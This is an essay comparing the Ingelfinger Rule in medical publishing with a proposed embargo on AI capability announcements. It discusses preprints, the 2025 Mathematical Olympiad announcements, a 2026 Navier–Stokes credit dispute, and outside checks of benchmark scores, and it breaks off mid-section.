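# The Ingelfinger Rule and frontier AI: would holding back capability results reduce hype without hiding safety findings?

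## What the Ingelfinger Rule is and how AI results become public

The Ingelfinger Rule is a journal's refusal to publish findings that the authors have already published or released elsewhere. It is named after Franz J. Ingelfinger, a physician who became editor of the New England Journal of Medicine in 1967. He stated the policy there in September 1969, in an unsigned editorial titled "Definition of 'Sole Contribution'". Other journals copied it, and editors came to defend it as a way to keep medical claims out of the news until specialists had reviewed them. For decades, it influenced when doctors and patients first heard of a discovery.

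Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, face no such restraint. They announce what a new model can do when they choose, usually before anyone outside the company has checked. People who find these announcements overblown might want to copy the medical rule. But its critics have long objected that it restricts the flow of information, and in medicine some of that information is urgent.

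### The 1969 editorial

The Journal already accepted articles on the understanding that authors contributed them to it alone. Ingelfinger's editorial explained what that meant, and the Health Journalism Glossary's entry *Ingelfinger rule* reproduces its main passages. An author broke the understanding by "willingly and actively" giving the same material to another publication, whether as a paper in a standard medical journal, a letter to an editor or a feature in a lay magazine. The sentence that became known as the rule required that neither a paper nor its "essential substance" had appeared elsewhere or gone to another publisher. Ingelfinger added "news media and controlled-circulation publications" in brackets.

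The rule's first targets were controlled-circulation newspapers for doctors, which went free to selected readers and relied on advertising for revenue. Lawrence Altman, a medical reporter at the New York Times, wrote the main critical history of the policy, a two-part article in The Lancet titled *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review* (1996). He traced the rule to a grievance that Wehrwein (1998) retells in *Strong Medicine*. Ingelfinger discovered that two free publications for doctors had already covered the details of a study he had printed, and "rather than conceding a scoop, he retaliated," Altman wrote.

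*The scientific journal, beyond experts* (Barata and Medeiros, 2026), a recent history of the two journals, gives a different version. In it, Ingelfinger refused to run a report the Journal had already scheduled because *Medical World News* had covered the study first, and he set the rule after critics attacked that refusal. The accounts conflict on whether the Journal ever printed the study, but in both the dispute began with the medical press, not general newspapers.

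Ingelfinger made exceptions for abstracts published in connection with a meeting and for press reports of a researcher's formal public talk. He admitted that interviews after such a talk were harder to judge. He counted the material as already contributed elsewhere if the speaker gave the interviewer illustrations, or if the printed interview covered nearly all the main points of the later manuscript. In a later version, included in the Journal's letters to authors, the editors extended the condition to pictures and tables and discouraged press conferences at meetings.

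These details suggest that the rule's first purpose was to protect the originality of what Ingelfinger printed. The operative sentence doesn't mention peer review, the assessment of a paper by outside specialists that a journal or conference arranges before publication. The rule barred an author who had published the same findings in another journal, even if reviewers there had approved them, but it let newspapers report an unreviewed conference talk immediately. An editor whose main aim was to shield the public from unreviewed claims would be unlikely to write such a rule.

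He was not the first editor to do so. Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who co-discovered electron spin and founded the journal *Physical Review Letters*, stated a similar policy in 1960, though it never became as well known. Goudsmit worried about the standing of physicists. *What Sam said* (Kleppner, 2009) quotes an editorial in which he observed that crackpots often made the front page and said he was sure that his authors "do not wish to be confused with these pseudo-scientists".

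Goudsmit also found such a policy awkward to enforce. In the winter of 1969 he read in the New York Times that astronomers had detected formaldehyde in interstellar space, a result his journal had in press. *Recollections of Samuel Goudsmit's humor* (Howard and Snyder, 2009) describes a half-hour phone call in which Goudsmit insisted that he could no longer publish the paper and threatened to send out blank pages in its place. He relented once he understood that the two men on the line had nothing to do with the leak. They learned weeks later that the source was a professor at another university. Penalizing authors makes sense only if they disclosed the result themselves, which is presumably why Ingelfinger wrote "willingly and actively".

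Biology also had a precedent in the 1960s, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran Information Exchange Groups, which circulated unreviewed papers among their members as memos. These memos were an early form of the preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. *The prehistory of biology preprints* recounts that in September 1966 editors representing 13 biochemical journals met in Vienna and agreed not to accept any article that had circulated as one of these memos. They decided this mostly without consulting their societies or editorial boards.

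### How the justification changed

Arnold Relman, who took over the Journal in 1977, gave the rule its best-known defence. By 1981 reporters and several medical editors were attacking the policy in print. Relman answered them in *The ingelfinger rule* (1981), where he described the rule as a way to discourage the spread of research reports in medical newspapers and popular media before the Journal had published them. He wrote that he believed in the public's right to know, but that it was important to "take time to make sure that the public is not misled". He thought newspapers should carry scientific news no earlier than the specialist journals.

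Barata and Medeiros credit Ingelfinger with this reasoning, but the words they quote for it come from Relman's editorial, published twelve years after the rule. The rule's wording had fitted a dispute over exclusivity. Relman gave the rule a new justification, that it kept unreviewed claims away from people who might act on them.

Relman returned to the subject in *More on the Ingelfinger rule* (1988), after Reuters had reported early on a trial of aspirin against heart attacks. He argued that the Journal's policies on prior release primarily served its readers, practising doctors and medical investigators, "but we think they benefit the public as well". People often attribute a stronger claim to him.

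The argument from public protection has force in medicine because patients can change their treatment the same day they read about a new result. When preprints moved online, the Journal's editors declined to exempt them from the rule. Bioethics Today's *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule* reports that the editors feared, among other things, that patients would stop taking prescribed medicines after reading material that is hard to interpret.

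By the time Altman wrote his history, 27 years after the editorial, many other medical journals had adopted the rule, largely because the Journal's rank gives its policies influence over medical publishing in general. The rule also spread beyond medicine. *We ought to get all findings out fast*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, described *Nature* and *Science* as including it in their instructions to authors. The piece distinguished a severe form, in which a journal would not consider a paper that had already received media coverage, from a mild form, in which it discouraged authors from talking to journalists before its own publicity had begun. Many journals have since loosened the rule for preprints, and medical editors have waived it for some urgent findings.

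### The revenue explanation

Critics say journals kept the rule to protect their income, because printing findings first attracts subscribers and a large readership attracts advertisers. Eysenbach (1999), in *Challenges and changing roles for medical journals in the cyberspace age*, suggested that print journals were trying to preserve their priority, their newsworthiness and their exclusive access to research papers, which had long guaranteed them circulation and paid advertisements. He also found it paradoxical that *Science* and the Journal treated manuscripts on the open web as already published, and so would reject a paper that its authors had posted there to get criticism from other experts. The journals justified this as protecting the public from unreviewed work.

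Wehrwein reported an estimate of $26 million for the Journal's display advertising revenue in 1997, which was on the high side because it ignored volume discounts. He put subscription revenue at around $24 million, based on at least 200,000 paying subscribers at $122 a year.

Relman came close to conceding the point in 1999, after the head of the NIH proposed E-biomed, a public database of papers with one section for work that had not been peer reviewed. Relman called immediate publication of unreviewed clinical studies risky. He also wrote, in a passage that Eysenbach quotes, that most clinical journals would probably get fewer papers, sell fewer subscriptions and earn less because of E-biomed, and that these losses could put them out of business.

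None of this proves why Ingelfinger adopted the rule in 1969. The figures come from the late 1990s, and so does Relman's remark, which concerned a rival channel of publication. Altman and Wehrwein were reporters whose work the journals' restrictions made harder, and Relman was an editor with a journal to defend. The best evidence for the commercial explanation is the rule's wording, which excluded a paper for having appeared anywhere else, however well others had reviewed it. Still, a policy can bring in money and protect patients at once. The editors who enforced the waiting period did profit from it, though, and that gave them a reason to keep enforcing it through decades of complaint.

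### The rule, the press embargo and peer review

Researchers and reporters often confuse the Ingelfinger Rule, the press embargo and peer review, partly because one journal may use all three. Relman distinguished the first two in 1988. The Ingelfinger Rule is an understanding with authors, and an author who breaks it loses the chance to publish in that journal. A press embargo is an agreement with reporters, who get early access to a paper if they publish nothing about it before a set time.

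Wehrwein reported that, in the late 1990s, medical reporters paid $297 a year for the Journal and signed an annual embargo contract. They then received each issue on Monday, before its official publication on Thursday. Reporters who broke the embargo lost their early copies. Powledge writes in *Face To Face* that Relman suspended Reuters' airmail subscription for six months over the aspirin story. He couldn't punish a reporter who had never signed up in this way. The Journal had much more power over authors, because they needed it to publish their work.

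Peer review is the only one of these arrangements in which anyone checks whether the findings are sound. It applies to the paper and binds neither group. Wehrwein followed the process at the Journal, which received about 2,500 research papers a year. Editors rejected about 900 themselves and sent the other 1,600 to outside reviewers, usually two per paper. The reviewers graded each paper from A to D on qualities such as accuracy and originality and recommended acceptance or rejection. About 600 papers received favourable reviews, but the staff rejected 350 of those, leaving 250 for publication.

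A journal can keep some of these arrangements and drop the others, as *PLoS Biology* did. Parthasarathy (2006), in *Science in the News*, explained that the journal reviewed its papers and asked reporters to respect its embargoes, but would never penalise an author for earlier press attention. She wrote that an embargo lets every outlet report on the same day, gives reporters about a week to interview the authors and their peers, and amounts to free marketing for the journal. It adds no scrutiny of the science, because the reviewers have finished by then. After a paper is accepted, the public can wait several weeks or even months for the journal to produce and publish it.

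Confusing the rule with the embargo can also keep researchers from talking to reporters. The Health Journalism Glossary warns that some refuse to discuss an embargoed study at all because they fear the journal will drop it. They may, however, discuss it with any journalist who has agreed to the embargo.

### How an AI result becomes public

AI developers publish both capability results and safety findings. A capability result is a claim about what a model can do, such as a solved problem or a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). A safety finding is evidence that a model, or the way people use it, could cause harm, or that a safeguard has failed.

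OpenAI's o3 model is an example of how a capability result becomes public. In late 2024 OpenAI tested the model internally on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's funding. On December 20 OpenAI announced in a livestream that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the problems, compared with under 2 percent for earlier models, but the public could not yet use it. In February 2025 OpenAI researchers posted a preprint about its performance in programming contests. OpenAI released the model on April 16 with a system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards. Two days later Epoch AI reported that the released version had solved about 10 percent of the problems in its own test.

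The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the version on sale differed from the December version. Even so, the higher figure had been public for almost four months before an outsider could publish a test of it.

The middle steps vary by release. A preprint may come months later or not at all, and developers now often announce a model and release it on the same day, so outsiders can start testing within hours. The developer's own results still usually come first, but an outsider can check a model before the announcement. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, tested o3 before the livestream, and the foundation's president presented the score during it.

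Safety findings follow a somewhat different route. Before releasing a model, a developer may give access to an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. The o3 system card included assessments from two such organisations, METR and Apollo Research. Some developers also write a risk report, their own argument about the dangers their models pose, and sometimes keep a fuller version private. The public version may be redacted, meaning that some material has been removed. All these documents can contain bad news about the product, and the developer has a large say in when they appear.

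Hype here means public claims about a result that go beyond the evidence for it. A company or newspaper turns an unchecked score into hype when it presents the score as settled, or treats a score on one set of problems as proof of a general ability.

A proposed capability embargo would address this problem at its source by requiring a developer not to announce any capability result until outsiders had checked it. It differs from a press embargo, which binds reporters until a set time, because it would bind the developer until the check was finished. It is closer to the Ingelfinger Rule as Relman defended it, which also tied the wait to review, but there would be no journal to reject a developer that announced early. OpenAI, for example, would have had to withhold the 25 percent figure for o3 until Epoch AI or another outsider had run the test.

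Safety findings could still be published immediately. But some results are both capability results and safety findings, such as when a model breaks into a computer system during a test.

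## Why authors wait for a journal and AI developers have less reason to

A capability embargo would require AI developers to wait before announcing results, as authors who follow the Ingelfinger Rule already do. These authors wait because an early announcement can lead a journal they badly want to publish in to reject their paper. AI developers have much less to lose from a journal's refusal, and a rival can sometimes match their result within days.

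### The author's calculation

Suppose an author has finished a study and is deciding whether to talk to reporters. Let V be the value of a place in the journal and p the chance that the journal accepts the paper. Let G be what the author gains from having publicity now instead of at publication. Finally, let R be the expected loss to rivals, which is the chance that someone else publishes first during the wait multiplied by the damage that would do. The author does better to wait if

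p × V > G + R

The left side is what an author gives up by announcing early, and the right side is what the author loses by waiting. V is only the journal's advantage over the best alternative that would still take the paper. An author who could publish in an equally good journal that doesn't have the rule would lose nothing by announcing early.

Except for the acceptance rate, the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a clinical researcher values publication in the New England Journal of Medicine at 100 points. Wehrwein's figures imply that the Journal accepted about 10 percent of papers in the late 1990s, so announcing early means an expected loss of 10 points. Waiting means losing immediate publicity, worth 5 points, and accepting a 10 percent chance that a rival publishes first. The researcher would lose 60 points if that happened, so the expected loss is 6. Waiting therefore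 loses 11 points in total, one more than announcing early, so the researcher should announce early.

This changes if other journals copy the rule. Suppose the researcher also has a 50 percent chance of publishing in a lesser journal, worth 40 points, after the first one rejects the paper. If the lesser journal enforces the rule too, an early announcement forfeits another 20 points, and the researcher should wait.

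Suppose an AI developer has a new benchmark score. A journal article might help it recruit researchers, but its income comes from selling access to models, so publication in a journal is worth only 10 points. Immediate publicity is worth 30, because customers and investors are choosing between competitors. There is a 40 percent chance that a competitor will announce something similar first, which would lose the developer 50 points.

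| Invented case | Forfeited by announcing early | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical researcher, one journal enforces the rule | 10% × 100 = 10 | 5 + (10% × 60) = 11 | Announce |
| Clinical researcher, a second journal enforces it too | 10 + (50% × 40) = 30 | 5 + (10% × 60) = 11 | Wait |
| AI developer | 50% × 10 = 5 | 30 + (40% × 50) = 50 | Announce |

In this example, the developer would be better off waiting only if the penalty for not waiting exceeded 45 points. If every competitor also had to wait, the developer would no longer risk losing the race, and a penalty of just over 25 points would be enough. An agreement among developers would therefore reduce the penalty needed, but some penalty would still be necessary.

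Some medical organisations have been in a similar position. According to Bioethics Today, ICN Pharmaceuticals said at a 1987 press conference that its antiviral drug ribavirin slowed the progression of HIV. The company's stock rose significantly, and the US Food and Drug Administration later found the claim unwarranted. The Ingelfinger Rule was already 18 years old, but a company with a drug to sell presumably had less to fear from a journal editor than a professor seeking promotion did.

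The same calculation usually favours silence about a safety finding. The publicity is bad for the developer, so G is negative, and being first to reveal a fault in its own product rarely wins it customers. A developer therefore often has reason to delay publishing such a finding even if no rule requires it.

### How preprints weakened the sanction

In 1991 physicists began posting papers on the server now called arXiv, and mathematicians and computer scientists joined them. bioRxiv opened for biologists in 2013, and medRxiv for medical researchers in 2019. BMJ, a publisher of medical journals, co-founded medRxiv.

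Researchers generally accept that posting a preprint establishes who was first, so an author who posts one no longer risks losing credit during a long review. If the journal will still consider the paper, the author loses nothing by posting it.

Medical journals resisted preprints for longer than most. From 1995, the New England Journal of Medicine refused to exempt them from the Ingelfinger Rule, which deterred researchers who needed the journals. Bioethics Today notes that clinical researchers were wary of preprint servers because they feared losing the chance to publish in a journal. The Lancet later began accepting papers that had already been posted, as most scientific journals outside clinical medicine did. Each journal that changed its policy weakened the position of those that still refused, because their authors now had a good alternative.

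Bioethics Today cites a study in which 73 percent of the articles on preprint servers eventually appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and takes this as a sign that most preprints are of high quality. The figure also suggests that little of the old penalty for releasing findings early remained for those authors, since most of them still published in a journal.

### Timing rules in AI research

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, most of which accept papers that are already online. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for research on language processing, was stricter for several years. A policy it introduced for its 2018 conferences barred authors from posting a preprint under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until they received a decision. The policy allowed preprints posted before that period, but the conference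 could reject a paper that broke the rule.

The sanction resembled Ingelfinger's, but the ACL wanted to keep review fair. Its reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, and a preprint with a famous name or company on it can reveal that. The policy did not keep unreviewed claims from the public, since anyone could post a preprint five weeks before the deadline.

The ACL dropped the ban on early posting in January 2024. Critics had argued that it slowed a fast-moving field and was hardest on students and little-known researchers, who rely on preprints to get noticed. The evidence that early posting distorts acceptance decisions was also thin. *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (Elazar et al., 2023) analysed submissions to ICLR, another AI conference, from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that posting before review had at most a small effect on a paper's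 chances. The effect did not differ significantly between authors with many and few citations, or between higher- and lower-ranked institutions. Authors chose for themselves whether to post early, so the estimate depends on how well the study adjusted for paper quality.

Other conferences have allowed preprints but restricted publicity. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, told authors not to promote submissions to its 2022 meeting on social media during the review.

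These rules apply only to submitted papers. OpenAI announced o3's score on FrontierMath in a livestream and had not submitted a paper on it that a conference could reject.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, tried to make AI developers wait to publish their results. Students attempt six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. That year 630 contestants competed in Australia, and 67 won gold medals. The Express Tribune reported that the organisers coordinated officially with some AI developers for the first time. Olympiad judges certified those companies' results and asked them to publish on July 28.

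OpenAI was not among them. Its researcher Noam Brown said the Olympiad had emailed the company about two months earlier to propose a version of the contest in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) quotes Brown as saying that nobody offered an ordinary-language option.

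On July 16, companies cooperating with the Olympiad met its representatives and agreed to announce on July 28 or later, according to Mikhail Samin, an X user who was in touch with people involved.

On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Three former Olympiad medallists had graded the answers for the company. OpenAI posted the announcement at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia, after the closing ceremony. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), an Olympiad grader complained that an AI company had made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Employees of another AI company then approached graders with laptops at the celebratory dinner and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot.

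On July 20, Harmonic, a startup that builds AI for mathematics, wrote on X that the Olympiad's board had asked it and the other leading AI companies taking part "to hold on releasing our results until Jul 28th". The news story *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reported that Google DeepMind was moving up its own announcement in response to OpenAI's.

On July 21, Google DeepMind announced that its model had also scored 35 on the same five problems and that Olympiad coordinators had graded the work. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had now received permission to publish.

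Harmonic released its own gold-level result on July 28, the original date. According to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025), the company had translated the problems into a formal language so that a computer could verify every proof.

Hassabis and Brown gave different accounts of what the Olympiad asked for. Hassabis said it asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Brown said that he had spoken to one organiser, who asked only that OpenAI wait until after the ceremony, and that "at no point did anyone request that we announce later than that". Both accounts could be true, because the board made its request to companies that had joined the official process. OpenAI had stayed outside that process and so avoided promising to wait. It therefore probably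 broke no promise, though someone involved told Samin that it could probably have joined the July 16 meeting if it had contacted the organisers in advance.

The organisers wanted the delay to keep attention on the students, but they also had a practical reason. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a coordinator thanked Harmonic for waiting and pointed out that people in the Olympiad community travel home all over the world after the contest. They were largely out of contact, and so unable to answer reporters, when the companies were rushing to announce.

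The Olympiad could offer an official grade to a company that waited, but it could not punish one that announced early. Google DeepMind valued the grade enough to hold back over the weekend. OpenAI found its own graders and had two days of attention to itself. Its announcement also led a company that had agreed to wait to stop waiting, which fits the calculation, since a company gains less by staying silent once a rival has published.

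Other contests had the same difficulty. Minutes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI, 2025) record that its committee wanted an agreement on when AI results would come out, so that AI would not "chew up the headlines". The organisers had signed nothing with the AI companies and had set protocols only for the one competing on site, while two others competed remotely. The committee resolved to work with the companies as much as possible.

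The week of silence does not seem to have applied in 2026. That year's Mathematical Olympiad, in Shanghai, ended on July 20, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores by July 23. Xiaohongshu's statement referred to "the IMO's official judging process", which suggests that the organisers still graded AI entries but no longer made companies wait long.

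A newer contest, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, has written terms for companies. Its 2026 rules provide for companies to register their models in advance, set an observer fee of 1,700 euros, and let each company propose one jury member for the AI track, subject to approval (IOAI, 2026). A contest with written terms could add a publication date and disqualify any company that ignored it, but that penalty could be harder to use if entrants help choose the jury.

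### What waiting cost in the Navier–Stokes dispute

In the Olympiad case, OpenAI's early announcement drew some attention away from its rivals. A September 2026 dispute over a much larger result involved credit for a discovery.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been studying the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Buckmaster describes the project as a personal collaboration in which they used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

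By August 22 they had a computer-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. They held it back because the AI-written argument was nearly unreadable. Buckmaster wanted people to see a proper mathematical paper first and would have liked to spend weeks on it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company heard a rumour on September 1 that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and decided to try its newest internal model on all the open ones. A group of about 10,000 AI agents produced a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes, also with a smooth outside force, in about 88 hours, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

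OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians on September 6. They published their Euler result the next day in a form that Buckmaster himself called "AI slop", blaming outside pressure for the haste. OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

The two sides disagree about how OpenAI arrived at its approach. Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else who was trying to reach the prize problem by adding a smooth force, and that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It called an indirect influence unlikely but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models.

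Outside reporting gives each side some support. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's model had also solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model's method was totally different from the pair's. But the magazine also reported that OpenAI's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem used a method similar to theirs. That similarity could be the result of copying or of two groups finding the same promising route.

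They also disagree about the talks. Buckmaster says OpenAI made two offers. In one, the pair would publish first and OpenAI would follow a day later. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge OpenAI's model. He says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author, and that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

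In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never tried to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work, but thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words" about Buckmaster's career, and says he meant to ask why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the team had acted with "integrity and generosity" and had offered to let the pair go first. TNW points out that no independent process has tested these competing accounts of private conversations.

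Buckmaster and Alpöge kept the credit for their Euler result, which OpenAI acknowledges they proved first. But because word of the work got out despite their silence, they lost the time to write it up properly and the chance to be first to the prize problem by a route they had chosen months before. Publishing on August 22 might not have saved that chance either, since it would have shown every competitor where to look.

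Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in a post that even a rumour could now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" before the original project reached its potential (quoted in Wright, 2026, *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*). He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions.

The 88 hours matter more to a capability embargo than any other number in this episode. Medical journals could hold a paper for months partly because a rival needed months or years to run a similar trial. When an AI developer sends a result to outside checkers, more people might talk about it, and a competitor that hears only that the problem is solvable may catch up before the checkers finish. Quick checking reduces that risk. OpenAI lost nothing by waiting 17 hours for the Lean verification before it contacted anyone.

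### Who could penalise a developer

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, released a statement on September 11 describing a "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and those of mathematics. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by September 22. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, connects it to the companies' race to demonstrate their models by solving famous problems.

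OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they instead formed an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). On September 21, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had now solved more than 100 long-standing problems. Martin Hairer (2026), a Fields medallist who joined the group, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that its role was purely advisory, so companies "can choose to simply ignore it". He also expected them to spin whatever it said.

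After OpenAI announced that many results existed without giving details, AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and more than 600 replied. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. Unlike an embargo, it calls for any significant results they do produce to be released "as soon as possible". It says a mathematician who fully understands a proof should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody understands the proof yet, the company should still release it in a repository that no AI company controls, with a computer-checked version if possible. The company should also disclose the prompts, the estimated cost and how many problems of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve.

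When a claim gets ahead of its evidence, an embargo holds back the claim, whereas AGMAI wanted the evidence to come sooner. The list of failures is particularly useful against hype, because solving 100 problems is a stronger result if the model tried 150 than if it tried 10,000.

On October 6 OpenAI released its results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* stated that the company had drawn on recommendations from the advisory group AGMAI and was still exploring community-run alternatives that would meet them. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power". The association, which mathematicians had founded a month earlier, accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise and urged colleagues to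 stop working with the company.

That accusation is only partly fair. AGMAI did ask companies to stop the testing, but it wrote most of its recommendations for companies that carried on. A boycott can also hurt a developer only to the extent that it needs the people who join. OpenAI benefits from mathematicians who explain its results and lend them credibility, but it can find and check proofs without them. Experts can also withhold comment, as Tao did after the 2025 Olympiad, when he declined to discuss any company's self-reported competition score unless the company had disclosed its method in advance. A company that hasn't done so loses an endorsement but may still get press coverage.

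Journals and conferences have the least influence over the companies. They may have some influence over the companies' researchers, many of whom want a publication record they can take to their next job. A conference could refuse papers about results that the authors' employer had already advertised. But this would punish researchers for decisions that their marketing department may have made, and the researchers could still post a preprint.

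Benchmark owners have more power if they keep their questions secret, because they can then refuse to score the next model from a company that announces early. Anyone can run a model on Olympiad problems once the contest is over, so OpenAI didn't need the organisers' permission. It is doubtful that owners can afford to refuse developers who pay for the benchmark, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath. A developer can also switch to a test with easier terms, much as authors turned to journals that accepted preprints.

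Large customers could insist on outside test results before they sign a contract. This would work best for products already on sale, but some of the most striking announcements concern models that nobody can buy. OpenAI said it would not release its 2025 Olympiad model for many months, and it found the Navier–Stokes proof with an internal system. Investors could also demand restraint, but existing shareholders tend to benefit when good news raises a company's value, at least until someone disproves the news.

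A government could fine every developer in its territory that announced an unchecked result. Of the candidates, only a government could both impose a large penalty and make domestic rivals wait. In the invented example, making rivals wait cut the necessary penalty from 45 points to 25. A government could not easily bind foreign companies, though, and two Chinese firms were the first to announce their scores at the 2026 Olympiad. In the United States, a law against publicising a true result would also face a free-speech challenge.

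## What outside checking changes in a capability claim

Making AI developers wait, if it were possible, would benefit the public only if outside checkers then corrected some of the claims or stopped them from coming out. Medical researchers have measured how often this happens by comparing preprints with the versions that journals later published. The evidence on AI is patchier, with one systematic comparison of test scores and several well-documented cases.

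### Preprints and their published versions

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) examined 184 biomedical papers that were posted as preprints and then published in a journal by the end of April 2020. Four annotators compared the two versions of each abstract and classified every change in meaning. They found a major change to a main conclusion in 17.2 percent of the abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2 percent of the others. More than half of the abstracts changed slightly, for instance by softening a conclusion, and most of the rest kept the same meaning. In one case, a published conclusion contradicted the one in the preprint.

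These papers were published unusually quickly. Journals had published only 3 or 4 percent of the preprints in the wider data set by then. Reviewers probably found little to object to in papers that passed review so fast.

Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, allowed more time. They searched for journal versions of medRxiv's new September 2020 preprints two years after posting, which gave them 547 clinical studies to compare. The interpretation stayed the same in 96.2 percent of them. Numerical results changed more often. Of the 535 pairs that reported them, 101 differed on the study's main outcome, but in 66 of those the effect still pointed the same way and the statistics still supported it. An effect changed direction, or gained or lost statistical significance, in only five pairs.

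Both studies probably miss some of what review does. They could compare only papers that reached a journal, and 23 percent of the medRxiv preprints had not done so after two years. Reviewers may have rejected the worst of these. Janda and colleagues also used the latest version of each preprint, which some authors may already have revised in response to reviewers' comments. But authors also correct their own mistakes and add new data, so not every change is due to review.

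These changes took a long time. In the medRxiv sample, the median time from preprint to journal publication was six months. *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* cites earlier research that found a median of 224 days between submission and publication at general medical journals, with a range of 24 to 1,034 days.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much harm a wait has to prevent. If review changes the interpretation of 3.8 percent of papers, about 25 sound papers wait for every one it corrects. At six months each, that is 150 months of delay per correction, so the wait is worthwhile only if one uncorrected paper does more harm than that delay. With the 17.2 percent that Brierley and colleagues found for COVID-19 abstracts, the delay falls to about 29 months per correction. A misleading claim about a common drug might well do that much harm. But even at 3.8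 percent, if a check took two days instead of six months, the delay would be only 50 days per correction. The case for a capability embargo therefore depends on how quickly outsiders can check a claim as well as how often they find something wrong.

### Developers' scores and independent tests

Outsiders can check many AI claims quickly by rerunning the test. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It took eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer, and compared their published scores with its own results. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement was rare.

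OpenAI, for example, reported 85.7 percent for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5. Meta overstated its score the most, reporting 69.8 percent for Llama 4 Maverick when Epoch AI measured 67. DeepSeek reported a slightly lower score for R1 than Epoch AI measured.

The comparison could not have detected a small exaggeration. Epoch AI's own scores had a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so a developer's score would have had to be roughly 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be significant. Seven of the eight developers had reported their own scores, and the eighth, Mistral, had endorsed a third party's. Six of those seven reported higher scores than Epoch AI measured, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. Chance could easily explain these differences, and even a real gap of that size would be too small to mislead many people.

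Developers also know that anyone can obtain the GPQA questions and repeat the test, which gives them a good reason to report the score honestly. They may be less careful with tests that outsiders can't repeat, and Epoch AI warns that its finding may not apply to other benchmarks. For a public benchmark, an embargo would hold back many accurate scores to correct very few inaccurate ones.

### What happened to o3's score

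On FrontierMath, o3 scored about 25 percent at its announcement in December 2024 and 10 percent after its release the following April. That gap was much larger than any in the GPQA comparison.

The two tests differed in several ways. Epoch AI used 290 problems, while OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. OpenAI's higher score came from a run that used a lot of computing power. Its December chart also showed a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, from a run that used less. OpenAI staff later said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

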